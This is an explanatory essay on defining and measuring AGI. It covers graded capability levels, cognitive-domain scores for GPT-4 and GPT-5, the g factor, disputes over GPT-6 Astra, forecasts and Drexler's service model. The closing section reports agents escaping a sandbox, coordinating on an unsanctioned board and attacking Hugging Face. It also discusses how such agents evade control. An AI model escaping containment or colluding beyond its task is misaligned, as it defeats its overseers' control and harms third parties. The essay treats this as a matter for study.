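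That grade depends on what "most" means. Morris and colleagues expect the required share of tasks to be very high but probably below 100%, and they decline to give a number. A system that reached level 2 on 70 tasks out of 100 would be a Competent AGI if the threshold were 50% and an Emerging AGI if it were 90%. They also do not list the tasks, but propose a "living benchmark" to which testers would keep adding new ones. Researchers who use the grid share a vocabulary but could still grade the same system differently.

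Human percentiles also work badly at the top of the grid. AlphaFold is at level 5 because it predicts protein structures better than the world's top scientists. But scientists normally find structures by experiment or with other software, so there is hardly any distribution of human performance to compare it with. AlphaZero is also at level 5, but KataGo, which learned in a similar way, can lose to a person who knows the ring trick. A percentile based on typical play can miss such a weakness.

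No one person could meet the standard in the general column. A typical lawyer is near the median for lawyers but is not also a skilled chemist and translator. A system at the median of skilled adults in most fields would have a wider range of skills than any individual.

A September 2025 version of the paper renames level 4 "Exceptional" but keeps the 2023 placements. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) reports that the systems of about 2024 were still only Emerging AGI under this scheme. It also offers a graded scale of generality, whereas the grid has only two columns for breadth. A system such as Gato, with its 604 tasks, fits neither column well.

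Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* describes GPT-6 Astra as "competent AGI", but uses Forrester's own scale, on which a competent AGI works within a specific domain under close supervision. Morris and colleagues would probably classify such a system as narrow.

### Ten abilities worth ten points each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. It takes its list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which psychologists developed by studying which test scores tend to rise and fall together. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes the theory as having three layers, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as short-term memory in the middle, and more than 80 narrow abilities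 at the bottom.

Hendrycks and colleagues, who include the CHC theorist Kevin McGrew, use ten domains from the middle layer. They leave out physical and sensory abilities such as touch and smell. Each domain is worth 10 points out of 100:

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
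| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

These figures date from October 2025. In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models, so the published scores do not cover GPT-6 or the current Claude models.

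Four of the reasoning points come from Raven's Progressive Matrices, puzzles in which the test taker works out the pattern in a grid and fills in the missing piece. Hendrycks and colleagues test models on two private sets of these puzzles, presented both in words and in pictures. In each format, a model gets no points for scoring below the human median, one point for scoring between the 50th and 90th percentiles, and two for scoring at the 90th or above. GPT-5 got two of the four points.

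Nine people in ten would lose marks under that rule, so most well-educated adults would score below 100%. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect score represents someone who has mastered everything in the tests, not someone with a college degree. Without a score for a typical adult, it is hard to tell how far below that level GPT-5 was. Burnell and colleagues similarly complain that existing benchmarks of progress towards AGI lack robust comparisons with human performance.

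### Why GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage

Long-term memory storage is the ability to take in and keep new information. Linking unrelated facts is worth four points, remembering the gist of stories and events is worth three, and word-for-word recall is worth three. In one sample task, the tester introduces several fictional people and asks, after 48 hours' worth of other experiences, which of them was the botanist. In another, the tester teaches the model an invented cipher and later asks it to encrypt a message, giving only the cipher's name. The model may also have to follow a user's preference for the Oxford comma a week after hearing it, without a reminder.

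The tester must start a new session before asking, with external tools such as internet search switched off. Otherwise the model could reread the conversation, and the test would measure its working memory instead. GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored zero on all three parts. This follows almost directly from how the models work, because under these conditions a model with fixed weights and an empty context has nowhere to store information from the earlier session.

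Hendrycks and colleagues regard this as perhaps the most important obstacle to AGI. They use the term "capability contortions" for ways of using a strength to hide a weakness, such as putting an entire codebase into a model's context because the model can't remember it. They consider this inefficient and expect it to fail on work that needs days or weeks of accumulated experience. They suggest adding a memory module that continually adjusts the model's weights as it learns.

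### A profile for each system

The Google DeepMind framework of March 2026, by Burnell and colleagues, lists eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions (such as planning and resisting habits). It adds two that combine the others, problem solving and social cognition. The framework gives no total score for the ten faculties.

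To test a system, researchers first give it a broad set of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, but an independent body should be able to check them. Researchers then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a large, demographically representative sample of adults who have completed secondary school. Finally, they plot the percentage of people that the system outperforms in each faculty. A system below the median in any faculty is likely to struggle with some real-world work, while one above the median in all ten faculties should do well in many situations.

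Few people are likely to meet this standard themselves. If scores are normally distributed and the correlation between any two faculties is 0.5, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, about one person in 11 would score above the median in all ten. A system could therefore miss the standard and still be as capable as most people, although its weak faculties might be much weaker than theirs.

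The paper's three profiles are all of imaginary systems, because many of the tests needed to profile a real one do not exist. To get more tests, Burnell and colleagues launched a competition with Kaggle offering $200,000 in prizes. From March 17 to April 16, 2026, entrants could submit tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions or social cognition and try them on leading models. The organisers planned to announce the results on June 1. *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026) describes the Optimizer Benchmark, an entry in the executive functions track.

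The competition asked for tests, which belong to the first stage. A human sample would still have to take them before anyone could draw a profile. Kaggle also wants its hackathon results to be open source so that others can use them, according to a summary of a Kaggle talk by AI Engineer. Open entries are useful as designs, but developers can train models on published questions, so the framework would need new private versions.

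### The g factor in people

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem unrelated. He proposed that a single general ability, *g*, was responsible. Psychologists can measure it with the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation between people. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reports that this sum typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in human scores. It also predicts education, job performance and health, and different sets of tests produce nearly the same ranking of people.

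Because of *g*, a short test can reveal a good deal about a person. Someone who does well on Raven's puzzles would probably also do well on a vocabulary test.

The correlation between people's scores on different tests does not prove that a general ability exists. Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that it could arise because different tests draw on some of the same mental processes. Suppose the mind has 100 small, unrelated processes, and each test uses a random 50 of them. Any two tests share about 25, so their scores have a correlation of about 0.5. In a set of ten such tests, one factor would account for about 55% of the variation, much as in real data, although none of the processes is general. Other psychologists suggest that abilities become correlated because they help one another develop.

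### A common factor in model scores

Krakauer applied the same method to language models, with models in place of people and benchmarks in place of mental tests. The data covered 14 benchmarks and 39 models from February 2019 to December 2025, but more than half of the scores were missing. Nineteen models had scores on the same five benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics, coding and advanced science. A single factor accounted for 90% of the variation. An earlier study by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found 66% across 591 models.

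Part of this is progress, since older models are worse at nearly everything. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the factor still accounted for 77%. Models also learn from much the same text, and their developers try to raise scores on the same well-known benchmarks. The common factor is a real statistical pattern, but any of these causes could produce it without a general ability. Ilić and Gignac prefer the term "achievement" because the scores seem to reflect acquired knowledge more than an ability to reason about new problems.

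The "fall" in Krakauer's title is much less certain. On four benchmarks, the factor accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among the next seven, and 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards. Krakauer suggests that depth of reasoning and breadth of recall had begun to vary separately in models trained to reason at length, but acknowledges that four models are too few to confirm this. When Krakauer instead added the models one by one to a growing set, the factor always accounted for more than 90% of the variation. The later models also scored close to the maximum on some of these benchmarks, which leaves little real variation to analyse.

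Krakauer also looked for specialised abilities by removing the common factor from the five-benchmark data. The ten remaining correlations averaged −0.24, and seven were negative. But the five benchmarks contribute almost equally to the factor, so removing it leaves each model with five scores that add up to nearly zero. The average correlation should then be about −0.25 for almost any group of models. The correlations between individual pairs are better evidence. Competition mathematics was still positively correlated with advanced science, as was school mathematics with coding, while school mathematics and advanced science were negatively correlated.

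Even a very strong common factor can't reveal a weakness that all the models share. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for memory storage. If every model did, the scores would not vary, and the test would drop out of the analysis. In this respect *g* is a poor guide to the distance from human ability, because it describes only how the members of a group differ.

### Tests that mean something different for machines

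Tests designed for people don't check for many abilities that nearly all adults have, so a machine can pass them without those abilities. A person who passes a calculus exam can almost certainly remember yesterday's conversation, but GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none for memory storage. Morris and colleagues warned in 2023 that researchers should check whether psychological tests suit machines before using them.

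Even reading is a different task for a language model, which receives text directly as tokens and doesn't have to pick out letters and words by eye as a person does. Burnell and colleagues call this in one sense an "easier" version of reading, though it also contributes to models' trouble with spelling. They propose that an AGI should understand a text at least as well as a person who sees it on a page.

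Familiarity is another problem, since a model may have trained on thousands of puzzles that a person is seeing for the first time. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend rewording questions and using similar but distinct ones. They also define the tasks in general terms and usually treat a high score on a particular set of questions as necessary but not sufficient. Burnell and colleagues want several kinds of task for each faculty, so that a trick that works in one format does not decide the result. These measures help against memorised answers, but they can't justify assuming that a good result on one ability implies a normal level of the others, so both groups test the abilities separately.

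*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that relying on an existing theory prevents a company from quietly dropping the domains in which its model does badly, because psychologists settled the main abilities before the dispute about AI began. But it says that the evidence from people supports the theory as an account of people, and that later decisions about how to adapt and weight the tests for AI need support of their own. It adds that covering ten domains is not the same as coping with unfamiliar conditions.

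Hendrycks and colleagues accept part of this argument. In people, reasoning tests such as Raven's strongly predict other abilities, but the researchers do not assume that this holds for AI, so they give reasoning no extra weight.

### Memory supplied by the harness

Suppose an agent writes "Ana is the botanist" in a file and reads the file two days later. If the file counts as an external tool, Hendrycks and colleagues would have the tester remove it, and the agent would fail. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including built-in tools, and accept any method of retaining information, so the same agent would pass.

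The choice can change a score considerably. If notes of this kind had earned GPT-5 all ten points for memory storage, its total would have been 67% instead of 57%.

Burnell and colleagues give practical reasons for testing whole systems: companies often do not disclose how their systems work, the parts may be hard to separate, and a test of the model alone would not show how the product performs. They acknowledge a drawback, which they compare to deciding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator. For example, if a system can search the internet, a test of historical knowledge becomes a test of searching. They require at least that the people in the human sample have the same tools.

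Whether to count the notes depends on the purpose of the test. An employer who wants to give an agent a month-long project should test it with its notes, because it will have them during the project. A researcher who wants to know what the network itself can retain should test it without them. If harnesses come to handle weeks of experience as well as human memory does, a zero on the stricter test will matter much less in practice, though it will still describe the model accurately.

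### What equal weights assume

Hendrycks and colleagues give each domain 10% because nobody knows which abilities matter most in an AI system, though they consider other weights reasonable too. But equal weights depend on how psychologists divide up the mind. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* lists long-term storage and retrieval as one ability, while Hendrycks and colleagues count them as two. Merging them would leave nine domains and raise GPT-5's score from 57% to 61%. Keeping all ten domains but giving memory storage a fifth of the total weight, with the rest shared equally, would lower the score to 51%. Universal intelligence has a similar problem with the choice of reference machine, but that choice can reverse the result completely, while these changes move GPT-5's score by only a few points.

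Adding up the domain scores also lets strength in one domain make up for weakness in another. A system with full marks in nine domains and none for memory storage would score 90%, yet Hendrycks and colleagues say it would have a form of amnesia. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) responds to this use of an ordinary average. One could instead multiply the ten scores and take the tenth root, which would make the total zero if any score were zero. But raising this system's memory storage score from 0% to 1% of full marks would then raise its total from 0% to about 63%.

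The frameworks largely avoid the search for a perfect formula. Hendrycks and colleagues advise reporting the ten separate scores along with the total. Burnell and colleagues report only the profile, but they still have to combine several tasks within each faculty, so a smaller version of the weighting problem remains.

### Legg's two yardsticks

Shane Legg helped write the 2007 formula, which was meant to apply to any agent without depending on human abilities. He also co-wrote the papers by Morris and colleagues and by Burnell and colleagues, both of which measure machines against people.

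Neither paper presents this as a retraction. Morris and colleagues review nine ways of defining AGI, and universal intelligence is not among them. They credit Legg with a separate description of AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can. They also want tests to reflect what people value, including social and artistic value, even when it is hard to score automatically. Most of the short programs that dominate the 2007 formula have no such value. Burnell and colleagues argue that a system with all the cognitive abilities of people would be a historic and philosophical milestone and have countless uses, such as personal tuition and scientific research.

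These reasons concern a particular milestone, which the formula does not identify. Legg and Hutter left open where people would rank on their scale, so even an exact score would not show how close a machine was to human ability. A human yardstick can show this, at least for the abilities it includes. It is less informative about abilities that people do not have. Morris and colleagues imagine a superintelligence that could decode thoughts from brain signals or communicate with animals, and Burnell and colleagues note that some machines already perceive their surroundings by laser. Burnell and colleagues expect to revise their list of ten faculties as AI systems develop abilities that do not fit it.

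## Has general capability been reached, and is it the right target?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there." He was vaguer before the release, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, where he said that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold", and that the definition had turned out to be blurry.

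Three days after the release, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) notes that Nvidia made the chips that trained Astra and had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. Huang therefore had a financial reason to make the claim, though that does not make it false. He also gave no definition of AGI. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that in March he had defined it as the ability to create a $1 billion company, but he did not mention that test in September. On an earnings call shortly before, according to TechSpot, he had called the milestone senseless and said that AGI had already arrived for certain tasks, although other researchers call a system that is general only for certain tasks narrow.

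OpenAI's launch posts listed benchmark results and did not use the term AGI. Information Age reports that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" while suggesting that it was "sort of" here.

### Astra against the proposed tests

A week after the release, the AGI Society compared Astra's results with tests proposed since 1950. It found that neither Brockman nor Huang had named a definition, a test or a threshold, and that no empirical test of AGI is generally accepted. The proposed tests range from Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine must pass for a person in conversation, to Steve Wozniak's test of whether a machine can make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen.

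Astra had direct results for only some of them. For the imitation game, the comparison relies on evidence from earlier GPT models. Astra's scores were uneven. It got 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line.

The Society also warned against crediting one system with the work of another. OpenAI announced a result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow within days of the AGI claims, but a more capable internal model produced the proof, and Astra formalised and verified it. A company whose models can together do many things has not necessarily built one model that can do them all.

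### The Marcus–Brundage tasks

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, answered Huang within hours. He wrote that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", Forrester reports. He pointed instead to ten tasks from his December 2024 bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus and Brundage agreed that success at eight of the ten would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI.

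| Ability required | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adult | Follow a new film and know when to laugh; understand a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without inventions; learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours |
| Human expert | Write persuasive legal briefs that cite only real cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description |
| The most capable people | Write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre discoveries; turn published proofs into a form a computer can check |

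If AI systems can do eight of these by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise Brundage will give $20,000 to one of Marcus's choice. Ten entirely separate systems would not count, but developers may tailor a system to a task using roughly a million dollars of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks so that the bet would not depend on progress in robotics.

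Only six of the tasks are at the level of an ordinary adult or an expert. To reach eight, a system that did all six perfectly would still need two from the last row, which hardly anyone could do. Forrester therefore objects that several of the tasks describe superintelligence. Eight successes would be good evidence of generality, but a system could fall short of eight and still be more general than any living person.

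0dev's *Jensen Huang Claims AGI Has Arrived*, an anonymous news summary, reports that Marcus credited Astra with only one or two of the tasks. Of the four hardest tasks, formalising proofs looks closest to being achieved, given the computer-checked proofs that AI systems produced that autumn. The bet's standard for this task is still demanding, because a system has to formalise 20 papers out of 20, from different areas of mathematics. A panel of judges might also count one of the autumn's results as a Nobel-calibre discovery. Unreleased models produced several of those results, which would count towards the bet but not towards Huang's claim about Astra.

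### How the definition decides the answer

People who agree about what Astra can do still disagree about whether it is an AGI. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser quotes Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, who thinks AGI came with the first large language models. He argues that those models were barely articulate but general, because people could ask them to do almost anything, unlike a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow. On this view, AGI requires generality but not a high level of skill.

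Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, disagrees because of how the models learn. He thinks a truly intelligent system would be far more compact than a person and would have read far less, yet would learn and reason better. Ben Goertzel, who has used Astra, finds that it speeds up his work but lacks a creative spark. A new benchmark record would not necessarily change either of their minds, because Bach is judging how efficiently a system learns and Goertzel is judging the quality of its best work.

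OpenAI has used more than one definition itself. Its charter describes systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, while The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) gives its definition as systems that are generally smarter than humans. These are some of the standards and the answers they lead to:

| Standard | Who uses it | Have current systems met it? | What decides the answer |
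|---|---|---|---|
| Can take on an open-ended range of tasks | Agüera y Arcas | Yes, for several years | Quality of work does not count |
| Could create a $1 billion company | Huang, in March | Not shown | No AI has done it alone |
| Outperforms people at most economically valuable work | OpenAI's charter | Probably not | Office work still needs correction, and many jobs are physical |
| Matches a well-educated adult in ten mental abilities | Hendrycks and colleagues | GPT-5 did not, and they have published no score for Astra | Memory has to last without notes |
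| Learns any skill as efficiently as a person | ARC Prize | Not claimed | Success at small games covers few kinds of skill |
| Matches the median person on most cognitive tasks | Genewein and colleagues | Not yet, in their judgement | Breadth |
| Does eight of ten set tasks | Marcus and Brundage | No, according to Marcus | At least two tasks need exceptional ability |

Brockman's position depends partly on what counts as memory. He told Stratechery that it matters whether a system can learn from its user and adapt, but not whether it does so by changing its weights or by writing notes. Hendrycks and colleagues might give no credit for the notes.

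The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that by the standard of a well-educated adult, "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI". As an example, he said that GPT-5.6, Astra's predecessor, needed three hours of supervision to move his playlists from one music service to another. One errand with an older model is weak evidence, but people would expect a well-educated adult to move the playlists unsupervised.

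### Would specialists that learn fast be a better aim?

Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that AGI is the wrong goal however one defines it. People believe their own intelligence is general, they write, only because they cannot perceive what they are unable to do. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player in history, but a program that beats him is easy to write, so he is bad at chess by any standard except the human one. Evolution made people good at the tasks that kept them alive and left them poor at most others.

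Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk had objected that this argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They said that a brain is general because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have limited time and memory, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

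That answer is sound, but it hardly weakens the definitions in the table. Morris and colleagues, for instance, require skill at a wide range of tasks that people do, and their grid does not depend on whether people could also learn to navigate by echoes. Goldfeder and colleagues call such definitions inconsistent because they describe something limited as general. To the objection that this is a quarrel about words, they reply that words matter when they name the goal of a whole field. A goal of copying people could, for example, lead developers to neglect useful tasks that people cannot do.

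The case for specialists rests on limited resources. A system that spreads its capacity over many tasks has less for each, and training on one task can damage performance on another, as it did with SIMA 2. AlphaFold 3 still predicts unfamiliar protein structures much better than general-purpose models. But the case depends on the specialist and the generalist having the same budget. A company can afford to spend far more on one model that a billion people will use than on a model for a single laboratory, and some of what the large model learns helps with many tasks at once. GPT-6 models placed small molecules in proteins more accurately than a specialised program.

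Goldfeder and colleagues would replace AGI with superhuman adaptable intelligence (SAI), a system that can adapt to exceed people at any task they can do, and to perform useful tasks they cannot. They measure it by how quickly it learns new tasks. SAI is a more demanding goal than most versions of AGI. A system that could learn to beat people at everything would be general in the ordinary sense, even if it trained a separate specialist for each task, as AlphaZero's algorithm did for each game. In practice, Goldfeder and colleagues reject the idea that a single trained model must hold every skill at once.

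Their measure also needs more detail before anyone could use it. They criticise tests of performance because the list of tasks never ends, but a test of learning speed needs a list of tasks too. They limit SAI to tasks that have "utility" and leave others to define that word. Measuring speed alone also gives higher scores to systems with more earlier practice, which Chollet's formula corrects for.

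### General capability from many services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, also doubted that general capability requires one general mind. He proposed that it could come from "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of AI services that each do a bounded task with limited time and resources.

The collection becomes general because some of its services develop new ones. Suppose a hospital needs software to read a new kind of scan. One service gathers examples, another designs and trains a network, a third tests it, and a fourth installs it. Each stops when its job is done and has no goals beyond that job, but together they can produce a system for almost any task that someone requests.

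Drexler applied the same reasoning to AI research, which consists of tasks such as choosing data, proposing designs and running experiments. As AI takes over more of these tasks, research speeds up and produces better tools for the next round, without any system rewriting its own code. He concluded that the usual picture of superintelligence, a single agent that improves itself and pursues long-term goals, is only one way to reach very high capability, and that developers could avoid it.

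The systems of 2026 partly support Drexler's picture. When Claude designed proteins in August, it ran specialised programs, much as he described. But Claude is a general-purpose model, and besides coordinating those programs it can also write the software and draft the report. Drexler's services would each have been a separate product. Developers have found it cheaper to give one broad network many jobs, and Brockman's stated ambition is the opposite of Drexler's: "We want to build one AGI, one system, one unified stack."

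Goldfeder and colleagues favor specialist systems because they expect better performance. Drexler's case also rests on control, since people can inspect the output of a bounded service before passing it on. If general models outperform specialists at most tasks, the performance argument fails, but a developer could still divide the work into bounded jobs and give each one to a copy of the same model. The control argument would then depend on whether each copy stays within its limits.

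### Human level as one point on a scale

In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein and colleagues, who include Hutter and Legg, treat human ability as a point that machines may pass without stopping. They mark three places on the scale:

- **AGI** does most cognitive tasks about as well as the median person.
- **Artificial superintelligence (ASI)** outperforms large groups of experts at virtually everything people do. As an illustration, it would reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010, and would take perhaps a tenth of the time.
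- **Universal AI** is AIXI, which has the highest possible universal intelligence and which no computer can run.

Genewein and colleagues doubt that progress would halt near the human level, because machines have advantages that grow with computing power. A developer can copy an AI system together with everything it has learned, run the copies faster and let them share their experience. A surgeon cannot copy a skill into another person. The researchers describe four routes from artificial general intelligence (AGI) to artificial superintelligence (ASI): more computing power and data, new kinds of algorithm, large groups of cooperating AGIs, and AI that improves AI. Several could operate at once.

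Goldfeder and colleagues reject Legg and Hutter's definition as infeasible because no system with finite resources could do well in every computable environment. That would be a good objection to a plan to build AIXI, but it is a weak objection to using the definition as a scale, since a scale can be useful even if nothing reaches the end of it. Engineers, for example, measure temperature from absolute zero even though no refrigerator can reach it.

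A more serious difficulty is that AGI, ASI and universal AI do not lie on a single scale. Genewein and colleagues define AGI and ASI by tasks that matter to people, but define universal AI by a sum over all computable environments, in which those tasks have almost no weight. A system could move from AGI to ASI by mastering medicine, law and engineering while its universal intelligence hardly changed. They say they do not use the formula literally, and they accept that real progress may be uneven. By late 2026 AI systems had proved theorems that specialists had failed to prove, while the best available models still failed to meet Epoch AI's standard for its own employees. Several separate scales describe that record better than a single position between AGI and ASI.

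### No generality without a stated set of tasks

Every argument so far takes some collection of tasks for granted. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, holds that the word "general" has no meaning until someone says which collection. Majumdar replaces the statement "A is an AGI" with

AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B)

where A is the agent, T the family of tasks, μ the probability of meeting each task, Π the measure of performance, and B the budget for computing, data, time and tools. The statement is true if the agent satisfies nine conditions. Five of them concern breadth, fast adaptation, transfer of learning, combining skills and coping with small changes. The other four concern autonomy, use of tools, accurate confidence and obeying constraints.

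Whether an agent meets the breadth condition depends on μ. Suppose an agent succeeds at every task on a computer and fails at every physical task, and the standard allows it to fail 5% of the time. It meets the standard if 2% of the tasks are physical, but not if 10% are. No person would count as general either if the standard required success under every possible mixture of tasks, since, as Majumdar proves, an agent's guaranteed average would then be its score on its worst task.

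Majumdar also claims that an arbitrarily small change in the mixture can destroy an agent's generality, but the proof works only for changes larger than the failure rate the standard allows. An agent that fails less often than the standard allows can remain general after a modest change. In the example, the agent that faces 2% physical tasks still counts as general until slightly more than 3% of the weight moves from computer tasks to physical ones.

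Majumdar also argues that no program can correctly decide, for every possible agent, whether that agent is an AGI. The reasoning resembles Turing's proof about programs that never stop. In practice, a tester wants evidence about one agent, which sampling can provide. If an agent succeeds at 1,000 tasks drawn at random from the stated mixture, the tester can be 95% confident that it would fail fewer than about 0.3% of tasks from that mixture. The evidence covers only breadth, and only for that mixture, but a buyer or regulator could use it. For the same reason, a developer can keep improving a system without first proving that it is general.

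The main point still holds after these corrections, and it applies to each of the other positions. Universal intelligence uses one choice of μ and sets no budget, and Leike and Hutter had already shown that its rankings depend on the reference machine. Genewein and colleagues concede that the choice of machine may matter in practice. SAI needs a list of useful tasks. Drexler's collection of services is general with respect to whatever people ask it for, so their requests at least provide a list. Huang's announcement named no tasks, so by Majumdar's account it was undefined rather than false.

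### What the forecasts are forecasts of

Forecasts of AGI differ by decades, partly because they predict different events. Two of the most prominent in 2026 came from the AI Futures Project, a small research group known for its scenario "AI 2027", and the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events).

| Forecast | Event | Date or probability |
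|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI can replace the best human AI researchers | Likely in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down a great deal |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028, depending on the forecaster |
| Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026 | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median expert 2050, median superforecaster 2047, assuming it happens this century |

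The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the group's forecasts for when AI will replace the best researchers sharply earlier. Previously, even the forecaster with the earliest prediction gave only a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. The main evidence for the change is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory.

Replacing AI researchers requires success in only one occupation, where computers can check much of the work. The panel in the Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) had to consider every mainly non-physical occupation, so the date depends on the last one in which AI succeeds. Suppose there are 100 such occupations, and AI overtakes leading professionals in 97 of them by 2028 and in the other three by 2045. Forecasters who expect this would say 2028 if the threshold is "virtually all" occupations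 and 2045 if it is "every" occupation.

Other differences in wording have the opposite effect. The AI Futures Project requires a higher level of skill, that of top experts rather than professionals at the 90th percentile. The panel's dates are also conditional on the event happening this century, and medians without that condition would be the same or later.

The survey panel answered in April and May, before Astra, the jump in ARC-AGI-3 scores and the autumn proofs, so some of its members would probably give earlier dates now.

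These differences are unlikely to account for a gap of about 20 years. Someone who expects AI to do all AI research by 2027, and expects that research to improve AI quickly at everything else, would not expect the last office job to be automated as late as 2050. Many on the panel presumably think either that AI will take longer to replace researchers or that faster AI research will not soon overcome obstacles in other occupations, such as scarce data or a need for long experience. Asking both groups both questions in the same month would show which point they disagree on.

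Financial markets provide an indirect forecast of economic growth. By Halperin's rule of thumb, as Roytburg explains it, each extra percentage point of expected growth adds about a point to interest rates after inflation. If investors expected AI to produce growth of 10% a year, those rates would be near 10%, but they are far lower. The economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that yields on long-term US government bonds fell on average by more than a tenth of a percentage point around major model releases. This is evidence that investors do not expect explosive growth soon. It is weaker evidence about AGI, because AI could match most office workers while a lack of factories, power stations and permits still held back growth.

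### What depends on the answer

Knowing whether Astra counts as AGI does little to help a government decide how fast to prepare. How quickly AI can take over AI research matters more, because it affects how quickly everything else changes.

Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar grows about 1.5 times a year, spending on computing 2.5 times, and the efficiency of algorithms 3 times. Together, these multiply the effective computing power available for AI by about 11 each year, which they round down to 10. If automated research doubled the yearly gain from algorithms from 3 times to 6, effective computing power after five years would be 32 times what it would otherwise have been. If each improvement also sped up the next, growth would be faster still. Growth could also slow down, because some experiments take a fixed time however clever the experimenter is, and each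 further advance may need more research than the last. Genewein and colleagues do not know which effect will be stronger, and there is no historical record of automated research to settle the question.

Some preparation makes sense even if AI capabilities stop improving. Genewein and colleagues expect the computing cost of a fixed task to fall at least fourfold each year. At a fourfold rate, a job that needs $1 billion of computing today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Small businesses and criminals could then afford research that only a few companies can afford now.

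The dates also determine how long people have to solve problems of control. The Next Web reports that on the day of Huang's post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay arguing that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Alignment means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. If AI can do such research in 2027, people will have to supervise it mostly with methods that already exist. A date near 2050 would leave time to develop and test new ones.

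Whether one system or many carry out automated research affects where that supervision has to happen. People could set a budget for each of Drexler's services, check what passes between them and replace any that fail. A fault in the training of a single general model could affect every stage of the work, including the checks. A large group of copies of one model has the same weakness, since they all share the fault, and copies can also cooperate in ways nobody planned.

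An incident from July 2026 suggests that dividing up the work is not enough. OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brockman told Stratechery that OpenAI had put the agents in a sandbox, an environment meant to confine them, and that they found very creative ways out. In its August investigation, METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Each agent had a bounded task, as Drexler recommended, but the barriers between the agents failed to keep them apart. A plan that relies on many limited systems needs limits that the systems cannot remove, and tests of whether the systems stay separate when they have a reason to cooperate.
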